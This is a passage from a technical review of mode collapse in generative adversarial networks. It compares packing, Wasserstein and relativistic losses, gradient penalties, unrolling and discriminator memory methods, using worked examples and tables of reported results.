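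Lucas and colleagues therefore mixed real and generated images in each batch and trained the discriminator to estimate the proportion of real ones. They drew a new target proportion for each batch, usually from the whole range between 0 and 1. If they had chosen each image by a fair coin flip, the proportion in a large batch would always be close to one half, and the discriminator could answer ½ every time.

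Packing joins the images into one long input, so the discriminator's first layer grows with the group, and the network has to learn from examples that the order of the images carries no information. Lucas and colleagues built a discriminator that ignores order by having each layer combine an image's own features with the average features of the batch. They proved that such networks can approximate any continuous function that ignores order. *SetGAN* (2019) also uses a discriminator that ignores order.

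On CIFAR-10, training with a discriminator that gave one answer per mixed batch produced an FID of 36.5, slightly worse than the 35.0 for minibatch discrimination. A variant that compared a separate output for each image with the proportion of real images in the whole batch, then averaged the losses, produced an FID of 23.7. Lucas and colleagues admit that this variant began as a programming error. The same basic architecture reached 29.3 without any group information when spectral normalization limited how sharply the discriminator's scores could change. Judging groups can evidently help on photographs, but the result depends heavily on how the discriminator does it, and FID does not separate gains in variety from gains in quality.

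### Groups and delay

A group discriminator can also be out of date. Suppose the earlier generator, which makes only A, faces a discriminator that can score each kind of pair freely. Real pairs are AA a quarter of the time and generated pairs always are, so the optimal score for AA is $0.25/1.25=0.2$. The generator has never made any other pair, so AB, BA and BB all score 1. The generator's best response is to make only B, and the two-output cycle continues.

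The discriminator that could detect only matches escaped the cycle because it gave BB the same low score as AA. It penalized any repeated output, including outputs the generator had not yet overproduced. The closeness sums in minibatch discrimination make this easy to learn. A packed discriminator has to generalize from one kind of repetition to another by itself, and the theorems about packing don't guarantee that it will, because they assume a discriminator that is always optimal.

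Packing still reduces the exploitation when the generator takes small steps. Against the fixed pair discriminator, a generator that makes A with probability $a$ has a loss of $1.61a^2$, compared with $1.10a$ against the ordinary discriminator. When A has fallen to a tenth of the output, eliminating it would lower the loss by 0.016 instead of 0.11, so the generator gets only a weak push to eliminate A before the discriminator's next update.

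The discriminator may have few updates in which to respond. Karras and colleagues observed that mode collapse tends to happen within about a dozen minibatches. It commonly begins when the discriminator overshoots and gives the generator exaggerated gradients, and the signals in both networks then grow together. They used the standard deviation layer, but to stop this growth they also rescaled the generator's internal features after each convolutional layer.

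## Wasserstein and other changes to the loss

Training the discriminator more fully between generator steps would make it respond to repetition sooner. But with the original loss, a well-trained discriminator can leave the generator without a useful gradient, which is why Barnett called the usual training advice contradictory. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) proposed a loss that avoids this conflict and claimed that it also gets rid of mode collapse.

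### Vanishing gradients

Suppose every real example is the point 0 on a line, and the generator always returns the point $\theta$. Unless $\theta$ is 0, an ideal discriminator outputs 1 for the real point and 0 for the generated one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then $\log 2$, whether the points are 5 apart or 0.001 apart. Moving $\theta$ slightly doesn't change the divergence, so the generator gets no gradient toward 0.

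The non-saturating loss enlarges the gradient when $D$ is near zero, but that gradient is still a multiple of the slope of the discriminator's raw score, so it vanishes wherever the score is flat. Real discriminators are rarely perfectly flat, which may be why the generator in Fedus and colleagues' experiment still reached the data from a parallel line.

Images can have the same problem. Weng's *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) points out that a generator may use only 100 random numbers to set the colors of 4,096 pixels, so its outputs fill only a thin surface in the space of possible images. Real photographs probably also lie on a thin surface, and two such surfaces barely overlap. In an experiment Weng describes, researchers froze a DCGAN's generator and trained a new discriminator against it. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by about five orders of magnitude within 4,000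 discriminator steps, even in the best case.

### The Wasserstein distance and the critic

The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a pile of earth and measures the least average distance that someone would have to move it to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p,q)=\inf_{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\|x-y\|$$

Each $\gamma$ is a plan that pairs the probability in $p$ with the probability in $q$. For the two points there is only one plan, which moves all the probability from $\theta$ to 0, so the distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the generator approaches the data.

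For images, nobody can search through all the plans. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used an equivalent formula:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_G)=\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[f(x)]$$

Here $f$ is a critic that satisfies the Lipschitz condition $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|x-y\|$, so its scores for two examples never differ by more than the distance between them. Without this condition, the critic could widen the gap without limit by scaling up its scores. If $\theta$ is positive, $f(x)=-x$ is an optimal critic. It gives the real point a score of 0 and the generated point a score of $-\theta$, and its slope is the same however far apart the points are.

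The critic trains to widen the gap in average scores, and the generator trains to raise the average score of its samples. The original algorithm used five critic steps for each generator step. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained GANs on photographs of bedrooms, the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the images improved. The estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence for ordinary GANs often stayed near $\log 2$ or rose, even when the images got better.

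### Limiting the critic's slope

The first way to enforce the Lipschitz condition was weight clipping, which resets any critic weight outside a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of that range. This caps the critic's steepness at some constant that depends on the network. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called it "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the condition, because a wide range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make gradients vanish.

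Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, confirmed these problems. Clipping pushed most weights to the two ends of the range, and the critics learned overly simple functions. In a 12-layer network, gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping ranges tested. The paper proposed adding a gradient penalty to the critic's loss instead:

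$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big]$$

The points $\hat x$ lie at random positions on straight lines between real and generated samples, and $\lambda$ is usually 10. The penalty pushes the slope toward exactly 1 because the best critic has that slope almost everywhere on the real and generated data. This version is called WGAN-GP.

A third method, spectral normalization, divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. No layer can then enlarge the difference between two inputs, and with the usual activation functions the whole network can't either. Spectral normalization also works with ordinary GAN losses.

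Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet photographs. If an Inception score above 5 counts as success, 147 architectures succeeded only with WGAN-GP, none only with the standard loss, and 42 with either. WGAN-GP clearly made training more reliable, but the Inception score is weak evidence about variety.

### Does the Wasserstein loss prevent collapse?

Arjovsky and colleagues saw no evidence of mode collapse in any of their experiments with the Wasserstein loss. They tried three generator designs on the bedroom photographs, and the simplest, a four-layer network without convolutions, collapsed noticeably under the standard loss but not under the Wasserstein loss. However, they judged collapse by looking at samples, and later counts on stacked MNIST showed that Wasserstein GANs do lose modes. The one Lin and colleagues tested without packing missed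 more than two thirds of the digit combinations.

The claim is that training the critic to its optimum before every generator step makes collapse impossible, because collapse comes from the generator's best reply to a fixed discriminator. But the Wasserstein loss is also an average of fixed scores, so that best reply is still a single output.

Suppose half the data are at 0, half are at 1, and the generator returns only 0. The critic $f(x)=x$ is then optimal. A generator fully optimized against it moves all its outputs to 1, or further if the score keeps rising. The optimal critic then slopes the other way, and the cycle between the two outputs repeats. The Wasserstein loss helps only because developers can train the critic nearly to completion without making the gradient vanish, then let the generator take a small step before updating the critic again.

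Even a perfectly up-to-date critic doesn't always show a collapsed generator the way out. If the generator returns a single point $t$ between 0 and 1, half the data are a distance $t$ away and half are $1-t$ away, so

$$W=\tfrac12t+\tfrac12(1-t)=\tfrac12.$$

The distance is the same wherever the point is. The best critic is $f(x)=|x-t|$, a V-shaped function whose score is lowest at $t$ and rises equally in both directions.

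If the generator instead splits its output, with half the samples at $t-s$ and half at $t+s$, the distance falls to $\tfrac12-s$, as long as both points stay between 0 and 1. The table compares the two measures for a generator with two equally likely outputs.

| Positions of the two outputs | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Both at ½ | 0.69 | 0.50 |
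| One at 0, one at ½ | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One at 0, one at 1 | 0 | 0 |

To recover the missing mode, one output has to move from 0 to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0.22 to 0.35 as soon as that output leaves 0 and falls only when it reaches 1, whereas the Wasserstein distance falls throughout the move. The Wasserstein loss therefore provides the path between modes that was missing in Unterthiner and colleagues' example, where an accurate discriminator kept the generator in one region. But the generator must be able to move some outputs without the others, and identical outputs all receive the same gradient.

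### A critic that is never quite finished

In practice, the critic takes a fixed number of steps per generator update. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied this using the example with one real point at 0 and one generated point at $\theta$, and gave the critic a single adjustable number, its slope. The best slope is −1 when the generated point is to the right of the real one and 1 when it is to the left, so it jumps when the generated point passes the real one. The critic can't make this jump in a fixed number of small steps. They proved that training then generally doesn't converge, although it does if the critic trains to convergence every time.

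WGAN-GP also failed to converge in this example. Its penalty pushes the discriminator's slope toward 1 even when the generator already matches the data, and that slope then moves the generator away again.

A generator with one output has no variety to lose, so this isn't mode collapse. It is the same kind of overshoot, though, that shrank the spread of Yang's generator to zero. The remedy is also similar. Mescheder and colleagues proposed penalizing any slope at all, either on real examples or on generated ones:

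$$R_1=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$$

In these penalties, $D$ is the discriminator's raw score. With the original GAN loss, either penalty makes the one-point example converge. Near the solution, the generator spirals inward if $\gamma$ is below 1 and approaches without circling if $\gamma$ is 1 or more. For general networks, the proof covers only training that starts close to a solution and takes small enough steps.

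Mescheder and colleagues then trained GANs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on large photographs of celebrities. Training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty, but remained stable with $R_1$. This supports the view that poorly damped training can cause collapse, since the penalty changed neither the basic loss nor the number of samples the discriminator evaluated at once.

### Is the distance itself responsible?

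In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) argue that these GANs don't minimize the Wasserstein distance. An accurate estimate would need impossibly large batches, and methods that better estimate the distance between batches produce worse images.

The distance also favors the wrong images because it compares them pixel by pixel. Two real photographs of different scenes can be far apart, while a blurry average may be fairly close to both. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a perfect generator, returning actual photographs from the dataset, had a larger average distance between batches than a set of blurry cluster centers. They attribute the success of WGAN-GP to its limit on the critic's slope and well-chosen training settings.

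In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested how much such settings matter. They compared seven GAN losses on four image collections, using the same networks for nearly all the losses. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each loss on each collection, then retrained the best version 50 times. The table gives the average FID for four of the losses, where lower is better. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

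| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no loss consistently beat the non-saturating one and that a larger tuning budget could matter more than a better algorithm. This slightly understates the performance of the clipped Wasserstein loss, which had a lower average on all four collections, though its lead on MNIST was small compared with the variation between runs. It was also more sensitive to settings carried over from another collection. The averages exclude outlier runs, most of which were severe mode collapses or failed runs, so we can learn little from them about how often each loss leads to collapse.

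### Comparing real and generated samples in pairs

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, introduced losses that compare real and generated samples directly. In the paired version, the critic $f$ scores one real and one generated sample, and the loss depends only on the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(x)-f(G(z))\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

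The critic raises this quantity and the generator lowers it. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into the probability that the real sample is the more realistic of the two.

Unlike packing, pairing puts only one generated sample in each pair. The generator's best strategy against a fixed critic is therefore still to produce a single output, so any protection against collapse must come from how the critic changes in response to the generator.

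Sun, Fang and Schwing, in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, analyzed this response for a finite set of real points, an equal number of generated points, and a discriminator that is always optimal. They proved that under the ordinary loss, if every generated point sits on a real point but at least two share the same one, the arrangement is a local minimum, so any small move raises the loss. For $n$ distinct real points there are $n^n-n!$ such arrangements, which is 21 for three points and nearly 10 billion for ten. Under the paired loss, every arrangement has a path to the correct solution along which the loss never rises.

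The earlier example with real points at 0 and 1 shows the difference. In the table, each loss includes an added constant so that a perfect match gives a loss of zero.

| Loss | Both outputs at 0 | One output crossing to 1 | One output at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Paired, fixed partners | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Paired, averaged over all pairs | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0 |

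The proof assumes that each generated point stays paired with the same real point, so the output paired with the missing point can cross the gap without raising the loss. But training draws new pairs at every step, and averaging over all possible pairs brings the barrier back, as the last row shows. The theorem may therefore not explain why pairing works in practice. Sun and colleagues also note that training may not follow a path of falling loss even when one exists.

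Their experiments do favor pairing. With data in two clusters, the ordinary GAN became stuck on one, and its discriminator gave scores of about 1/3 on that cluster and 1 on the other, as in the two-output example. The paired version escaped about three times faster. With narrower networks, according to the paper's appendix, the ordinary GAN failed to find both clusters in two of five runs, while the paired version found both every time. When 7s far outnumbered 5s in a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary GAN produced only 7s. The paired version produced 13 fives among 64 samples, close to their share of the data.

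On CIFAR-10, pairing lowered the FID from 49.1 to 33.8 for a standard convolutional network. With spectral normalization, which limits the discriminator's slope, the scores were 28.1 for the ordinary loss and 27.2 for the paired one. This limit removed most of pairing's advantage, although a larger gap remained for some narrow networks.

The paper leaves the Wasserstein loss out of its proof. It is a special case of both kinds of loss, because the average difference between paired scores equals the difference between the average scores. But under the Lipschitz condition, the loss for each arrangement is the solution to an optimization problem and has no simple formula.

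### R3GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combined the paired loss with both $R_1$ and $R_2$. It proved that the paired loss alone doesn't always converge, and that adding either penalty makes it converge when training starts close to the solution. It also tested the parts separately on stacked MNIST, using the same small network each time.

| Loss | Digit combinations found | Reverse KL |
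|---|---|---|
| Paired, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, with $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, with $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |

The runs with only $R_1$ failed because the discriminator's gradients on generated samples exploded. $R_1$ penalizes gradients only on real samples, which does little to control them elsewhere, especially early in training, when real and generated samples are far apart.

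The first two rows are more informative about collapse. Both runs were stable, but the one with the ordinary loss still missed 307 combinations, and its output was as far from uniform as an even spread over about 400 combinations would be. Stable training is therefore not enough to preserve variety, and the loss also matters. This is the clearest evidence for pairing, although it comes from one small network on one artificial dataset.

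The full model, R3GAN, uses a more modern architecture and also found all 1,000 combinations, with a reverse KL of 0.029. Even a perfect generator would score about 0.02 on a test with 26,000 samples, because random sampling produces uneven counts. Huang and colleagues list 959 combinations for WGAN-GP, 940 for StyleGAN2, a popular GAN for faces, and 992 for packing. These figures come from different networks, and Lin and colleagues had reported 1,000 for packing, so small differences mean little.

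R3GAN also did well on real photographs. On faces, its recall was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On CIFAR-10, its recall was 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the larger StyleGAN-XL, which had a slightly better FID. R3GAN reached these scores without the minibatch standard deviation layer that StyleGAN2 uses to increase variety. Its better image quality came more from architectural changes than from the new loss. In short training runs on faces, adding the loss to a stripped-down StyleGAN2 lowered the FID from 12.5 to about 11.7, and the architectural changes then lowered it to 7.0. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on large ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

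### Adversarial losses in fast diffusion models

Diffusion models usually cover the data well, but they are slow. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs, Huang and colleagues report a recall of about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.59 for R3GAN. R3GAN runs its network once per image, whereas the diffusion models in the paper's comparisons often need tens or hundreds of runs.

Adversarial losses can reduce the number of steps a diffusion model needs. DDGAN, for example, removes noise in a few large steps, and its discriminator judges the result of each step together with the noisier image it came from. In Huang and colleagues' comparisons, DDGAN needed four steps on CIFAR-10 and produced all 1,000 combinations on stacked MNIST, with a reverse KL of 0.071. An adversarial loss therefore doesn't have to reduce a diffusion model's variety. The noisy image already rules out most possible outputs,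 which leaves fewer modes to lose at each step.

Adversarial distillation instead starts with a trained diffusion model, the teacher, and trains a faster student model to produce similar images. A student that begins as a copy of the teacher has much of the teacher's variety at the start, but a discriminator that scores each image separately does no more to preserve that variety than it would in an ordinary GAN. Training the student to match the teacher's output for the same random input protects that variety better, because a student that returned one image for every input would have a high loss.

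## Generators that anticipate the discriminator, and discriminators that remember

Judging samples in groups and changing the loss both alter how the discriminator scores samples. Other methods try to directly address the discriminator's delay in adapting to the generator. Unrolled GANs account for the discriminator's next updates in each generator step, while other methods preserve what the discriminator learned from samples the generator no longer makes.

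### Simulating the discriminator's next updates

Metz and colleagues introduced unrolled GANs, which replace the ordinary generator step with the following procedure, where $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the parameters of the generator and the discriminator.

1. Copy the discriminator's current parameters, so that $\theta_D^0=\theta_D$.
2. Train the copy for $K$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ on real examples and the generator's current samples: $\theta_D^{k+1}=\theta_D^k+\eta\,\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D^k)/\partial\theta_D^k$.
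3. Score the generator against the updated copy, which gives the unrolled loss $V_K(\theta_G,\theta_D)=V(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)$.
4. Compute how $V_K$ depends on the generator's parameters by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backward through a calculation. The calculation here includes all $K$ updates.
5. Change the generator to lower $V_K$, discard the copy, and give the real discriminator one ordinary step.

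Suppose half the data are A and half are B, and the discriminator outputs ½ for both. Every generator then has the same ordinary loss, even one that makes only A. The table shows the unrolled loss if each simulated update is a gradient step of size 1 on the discriminator's raw scores for A and B.

| Simulated updates | Equal numbers of A and B | Only A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 1 | −1.39 | −1.28 |
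| 5 | −1.39 | −1.11 |
| Unlimited | −1.39 | −0.95 |

Training the generator lowers this value, so one simulated update is enough to favor the even mix. The discriminator still judges one sample at a time, but the loss now includes part of the penalty that repetition would bring later.

Metz and colleagues used unrolling only in the generator's updates. In $\min_G\max_D V$, the discriminator's maximization is the inner problem, so the generator's loss should include it. They also noted that the discriminator overpowers the generator more often than the reverse, so giving the generator extra information might balance the two.

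### The response term

The slope of the unrolled loss has two parts:

$$\frac{dV_K}{d\theta_G}=\frac{\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_G}+\frac{\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the samples while the updated discriminator stays fixed. The second, the response term, is the effect of changing the samples on what the discriminator learns during the $K$ updates, and therefore on its scores. If the generator shifts toward a single output, the simulated updates lower that output's score, so the response term opposes the shift.

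Training the real discriminator $K$ times before each generator step supplies only the first term, because the generator still treats the discriminator as fixed.

The difference shows up in the earlier game, where the discriminator chooses $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the generator chooses $y$ to lower it. Suppose both take steps of size $\Delta$, and the generator simulates one such discriminator step. This moves $x$ to $x+\Delta y$, so the unrolled loss is $xy+\Delta y^2$ and its slope in $y$ is $x+2\Delta y$. The first term contributes $x+\Delta y$ and the response term contributes the other $\Delta y$.

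With $\Delta=0.1$, if the generator follows the ordinary slope, $x$, the players are about 1.6 times as far from the equilibrium after 100 steps as when they began. If it follows the first term alone, they circle at about the same distance forever. If it follows both terms, they spiral inward, and after 100 steps the distance has fallen to about 60 percent of its starting value.

The response term is zero at both extremes of $K$. With $K=0$, no updates are simulated, so the discriminator's parameters don't depend on the generator's and $d\theta_D^K/d\theta_G$ is zero. As $K$ grows without limit, the copy approaches a maximum of $V$, so $\partial V/\partial\theta_D^K$ goes to zero. The generator then follows the same gradient as it would against a fully trained discriminator. Even unlimited simulated updates therefore can't move a generator out of a single mode if an optimal discriminator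 would keep it there, as in Unterthiner and colleagues' example.

### Experiments with unrolling

Metz and colleagues first tested the ring of eight clusters, where the standard generator cycled from one cluster to the next. With 10 simulated discriminator updates, the generator quickly spread out and settled on all eight.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, removing the response term made no visible difference on the ring, where training became stable with three simulated updates either way. Metz and colleagues suspected that the problem was so easy that the discriminator nearly reached its optimum at every step, so they made it lag by giving the generator five steps for each discriminator step. Stable training then needed five simulated updates with the response term and ten without it. The response term helps when the discriminator is behind, but much of the benefit on the ring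 came from scoring the generator against a more up-to-date discriminator.

The next test used a recurrent generator, which draws an MNIST digit one column at a time over 28 steps. Recurrent generators are hard to train, and this one was trained against a convolutional discriminator with a very different structure. Without unrolling, the generator collapsed to one shape at a time and cycled between shapes. With 20 simulated discriminator updates, its digits appeared to cover the whole dataset, though Metz and colleagues judged this by eye.

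The table lists the average number of Stacked MNIST digit combinations found, out of 1,000, with the reverse KL divergence in parentheses.

| Simulated updates | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 (5.99) | 628.0 (2.58) |
| 1 | 65.4 (5.91) | 523.6 (2.44) |
| 5 | 236.4 (4.67) | 732.0 (1.66) |
| 10 | 327.2 (4.66) | 817.4 (1.43) |

With the quarter-size discriminator, unrolling greatly improved the output but left it very uneven. A reverse KL of 4.66 corresponds to an even spread over only about 9 combinations, up from 2 or 3 without unrolling. With the half-size discriminator, the equivalent number rose from about 76 to 240.

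The baselines are also noisy. The 628.0 figure has a standard error of 141, so the gain of 189 combinations is not much larger than the uncertainty. In longer runs by Lin and colleagues, the standard GAN's averages were quite different, at 79 and 488.

Unrolling helped most where the discriminator was smallest. Metz and colleagues suggest that it effectively increases the discriminator's capacity, since the simulated copy can adapt to the generator's current errors. They had to shrink the networks to see any effect, because ordinary-sized ones produced all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020) also used smaller networks, because every algorithm it tested covered all the modes in a setup copied from earlier papers.

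Simulating more updates did not always increase variety. In the test with randomly colored digits, a single simulated update made the distribution of colors worse at all three network sizes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true colors rose from 0.073 to 0.142 for the smallest networks and from 0.034 to 0.050 for the largest. Metz and colleagues suspect that one update introduced oscillations. Five updates lowered the divergence to 0.049 for the smallest networks and 0.027 for the largest, but with 10 updates it was 0.075 for the smallest.

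The CIFAR-10 percentages given earlier, 61% for the version with 10 updates and 0.63% for the standard GAN, exaggerate the gap because they count only how often each version came closest to a training image. The average squared error fell from 0.0231 for the standard GAN to 0.0195 with one update and 0.0181 with 10.

Outside tests were less favorable. *VEEGAN* (2017), which introduced a competing method, reports that unrolled GANs with five simulated updates found 7.6 of the 8 clusters on the ring, but only 35.6 percent of their samples fell near a cluster. On the 25-cluster grid, they found 23.6 clusters, with 16 percent of samples near one. The generators found clusters partly by scattering their output widely. They found none of the ten clusters in a 1,200-dimensional space, and on stacked MNIST they found only about half as many combinations as an ordinary DCGAN.

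The main drawback of unrolling is the extra computation. According to Metz and colleagues, the computation for each training step grows in proportion to $K$. *VEEGAN* describes unrolling as a few orders of magnitude slower than the other methods. Five extra updates should not slow training that much, so the implementation may have been partly responsible.

### Steering what the discriminator learns

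An ordinary generator step lowers the loss by changing the samples. An unrolled step can also lower it by changing what the discriminator learns next. For the original loss and a single small simulated update,

$$V_1\approx V+\eta\left\|\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_D}\right\|^2.$$

The added term is how much the discriminator's next update would raise $V$. The generator therefore lowers its loss by making samples from which the discriminator can learn little.

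Steering doesn't corrupt the discriminator, because the response term is a derivative, the simulated copy is thrown away, and the real discriminator keeps training with correct labels. Steering is also compatible with the intended solution, since a generator that matches the data leaves the discriminator nothing to learn. But unrolling doesn't protect against flaws that take more than $K$ updates to detect, or that the discriminator is too small to detect at all, because the simulated copy learns little from them.

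Steering can be harmful in other games. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which each learner differentiates through the other's next update, much as an unrolled generator does. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) compared LOLA with LookAhead, which predicts the other learner's update but treats the prediction as fixed, and so lacks the response term.

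Their counterexample has two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. The riders pedal with efforts $x$ and $y$ and have losses $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$. The equilibria are the points where $x+y=1$, and the average loss there is zero. With steps of size 0.1, two LOLA learners can only settle where $x+y=4/3$, with an average loss of 4/9. Each learner pedals too hard because its update assumes that the other will pedal less in response.

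An unrolled GAN with the original loss avoids this problem. At an equilibrium, the gradient of $V$ with respect to the discriminator's parameters is zero, and the generator's loss is also $V$, so the response term is zero. The non-saturating loss doesn't guarantee this, because the two networks no longer optimize the same quantity.

Letcher and colleagues also trained GANs on a set of separate clusters. With ordinary training, the generator collapsed and hopped between clusters, while with LOLA it spread its output over all of them. LookAhead was much slower. Both networks used the same method in these tests, unlike in an unrolled GAN. The result still agrees with the finding that the response term halved the number of simulated updates needed on the ring.

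### Do discriminators forget?

A generator that cycles eventually returns to modes that the discriminator once rejected. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The discriminator normally trains on the generator's current samples, not its earlier ones, so it can lose the ability to reject the earlier ones.

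To test this, they saved a set of 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals while training a DCGAN on MNIST. They then trained a fresh discriminator on the sets in order, without returning to earlier ones. After training on a new set, the discriminator became much worse at recognizing the previous one as generated. This is direct evidence of forgetting, but the discriminator trained to convergence on each set, whereas in a real GAN the discriminator takes only a step or so before the samples change.

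Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, studied discriminators during actual GAN training. On the eight-cluster ring, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generator's samples from step 3,000 as real. On MNIST, they tracked the discriminator's scores for a few fixed generated images from step 10,000 to step 200,000. The scores wandered unpredictably under the standard loss, but stayed below ½ with a penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope toward zero between real and generated samples. These runs used plain gradient descent. On the ring, an optimizer with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier update, made the discriminator's gradients much steadier.

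However, a discriminator is not always wrong to raise its score for an old sample. In the two-output game, even the ideal discriminator, which has no memory, gives B a score of 1 once the generator stops making B. Forgetting is an error if the old sample is a smeared face that the discriminator had learned to reject, but if the sample is a perfect copy of a real one, a discriminator with a memory is solving a different problem from the one in the original theory.

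Collapse can also occur without forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran saw mild mode collapse on MNIST even when the slope penalty kept the discriminator stable. The discriminator's scores peaked sharply at the real examples and were flat elsewhere, so most generated samples received almost no gradient toward those examples.

### Replaying old samples

The most direct way to give a discriminator memory is to keep training it on old samples. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues did this in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016), for a network that makes computer-rendered pictures of eyes look more realistic. Half of the generated images in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from a buffer of earlier output. After each step, new images replaced a random part of the buffer. They worried that the network would reintroduce visual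 artifacts that the discriminator had forgotten, so they used replay to keep the discriminator from misjudging individual images, not to keep the network from producing repetitive ones.

Replay can also weaken the two-output cycle. Suppose the generator now makes only A, and the buffer contains equal numbers of A and B. If half of the generated samples shown to the discriminator come from the buffer, A makes up 75 percent of them. The optimal scores are then 0.4 for A and 0.67 for B, instead of 1/3 and 1 without replay. The generator's best reply is still to make only B, but switching lowers its non-saturating loss by 0.51 instead of 1.10.

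Thanh-Tung and Tran used Mescheder and colleagues' example, with one real and one generated point, to show how even one old sample can help. If the generated point is to the right of the real one, the best discriminator of the kind they studied gives scores that fall steadily from left to right. Points on the far left therefore score higher than the real point, and the generated point overshoots. When Thanh-Tung and Tran added an old generated point on the left, the score peaked at the real point, and the generator settled there apart from small fluctuations.

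They doubt that replay works as well for images, because the number of stored samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. Replay also biases the discriminator. Even a generator that matched the data exactly would receive unequal scores until the buffer matched the data too. The method is still used, and *Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies a similar half-and-half mixture to a discriminator for language-model outputs.

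### Remembering through the parameters

Salimans and colleagues proposed a form of memory that stores no samples. Historical averaging adds a penalty to each network's loss,

$$\Big\|\theta-\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\theta[i]\Big\|^2,$$

where $\theta[i]$ is the network's parameters at step $i$. The penalty pulls the parameters toward their average so far, which damps large swings. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves, loosely inspired the method. But a network with averaged parameters doesn't generally produce the average of the earlier networks' scores, so the guarantees for fictitious play don't carry over. Salimans and colleagues reported that the penalty found the equilibrium in small games where ordinary gradient descent kept orbiting, and they gave no separate results for images.

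Liang and colleagues instead protected the parameters that had mattered most for recognizing earlier samples. Their method adapts elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

to the discriminator's loss. Here $\theta_i^*$ is an earlier value of parameter $i$, and $F_i$ is the square of the loss's slope with respect to it, which serves as a measure of its importance. Older values gradually lose weight, since the first discriminators in a run are poor and not worth preserving.

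They compared several penalties on the eight-cluster ring over ten runs. The score in the table is a version of the Inception score, and the real data get about 7.87. The last column adds the KL divergences in both directions.

| Discriminator penalty | Score (higher is better) | Two-way KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 19.55 |
| Pull all parameters toward zero | 5.97 | 15.19 |
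| Historical averaging, with older values discounted | 7.31 | 13.32 |
| EWC, best setting | 7.67 | 11.90 |

The penalty in the second row is a useful control because it uses no information from earlier in training. It still achieved more than half of the improvement in each measure, so much of the gain from memory may come from restraining the discriminator in general. Historical averaging and EWC did better, which suggests that the information they preserve also matters.

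EWC lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 41.4 to 34.8 for DCGAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for WGAN-GP, which already limits the critic's slope. In a test on image captions, adding EWC to a text-generating GAN made the sentences more fluent but slightly less varied.

Metz and colleagues tried keeping old discriminators. On the ring, they trained the generator against a group of the most recent ones, which didn't visibly improve stability. They then used five discriminators saved at longer intervals, and training became less stable as the intervals grew. In some runs the generator's samples left the plotted area altogether.

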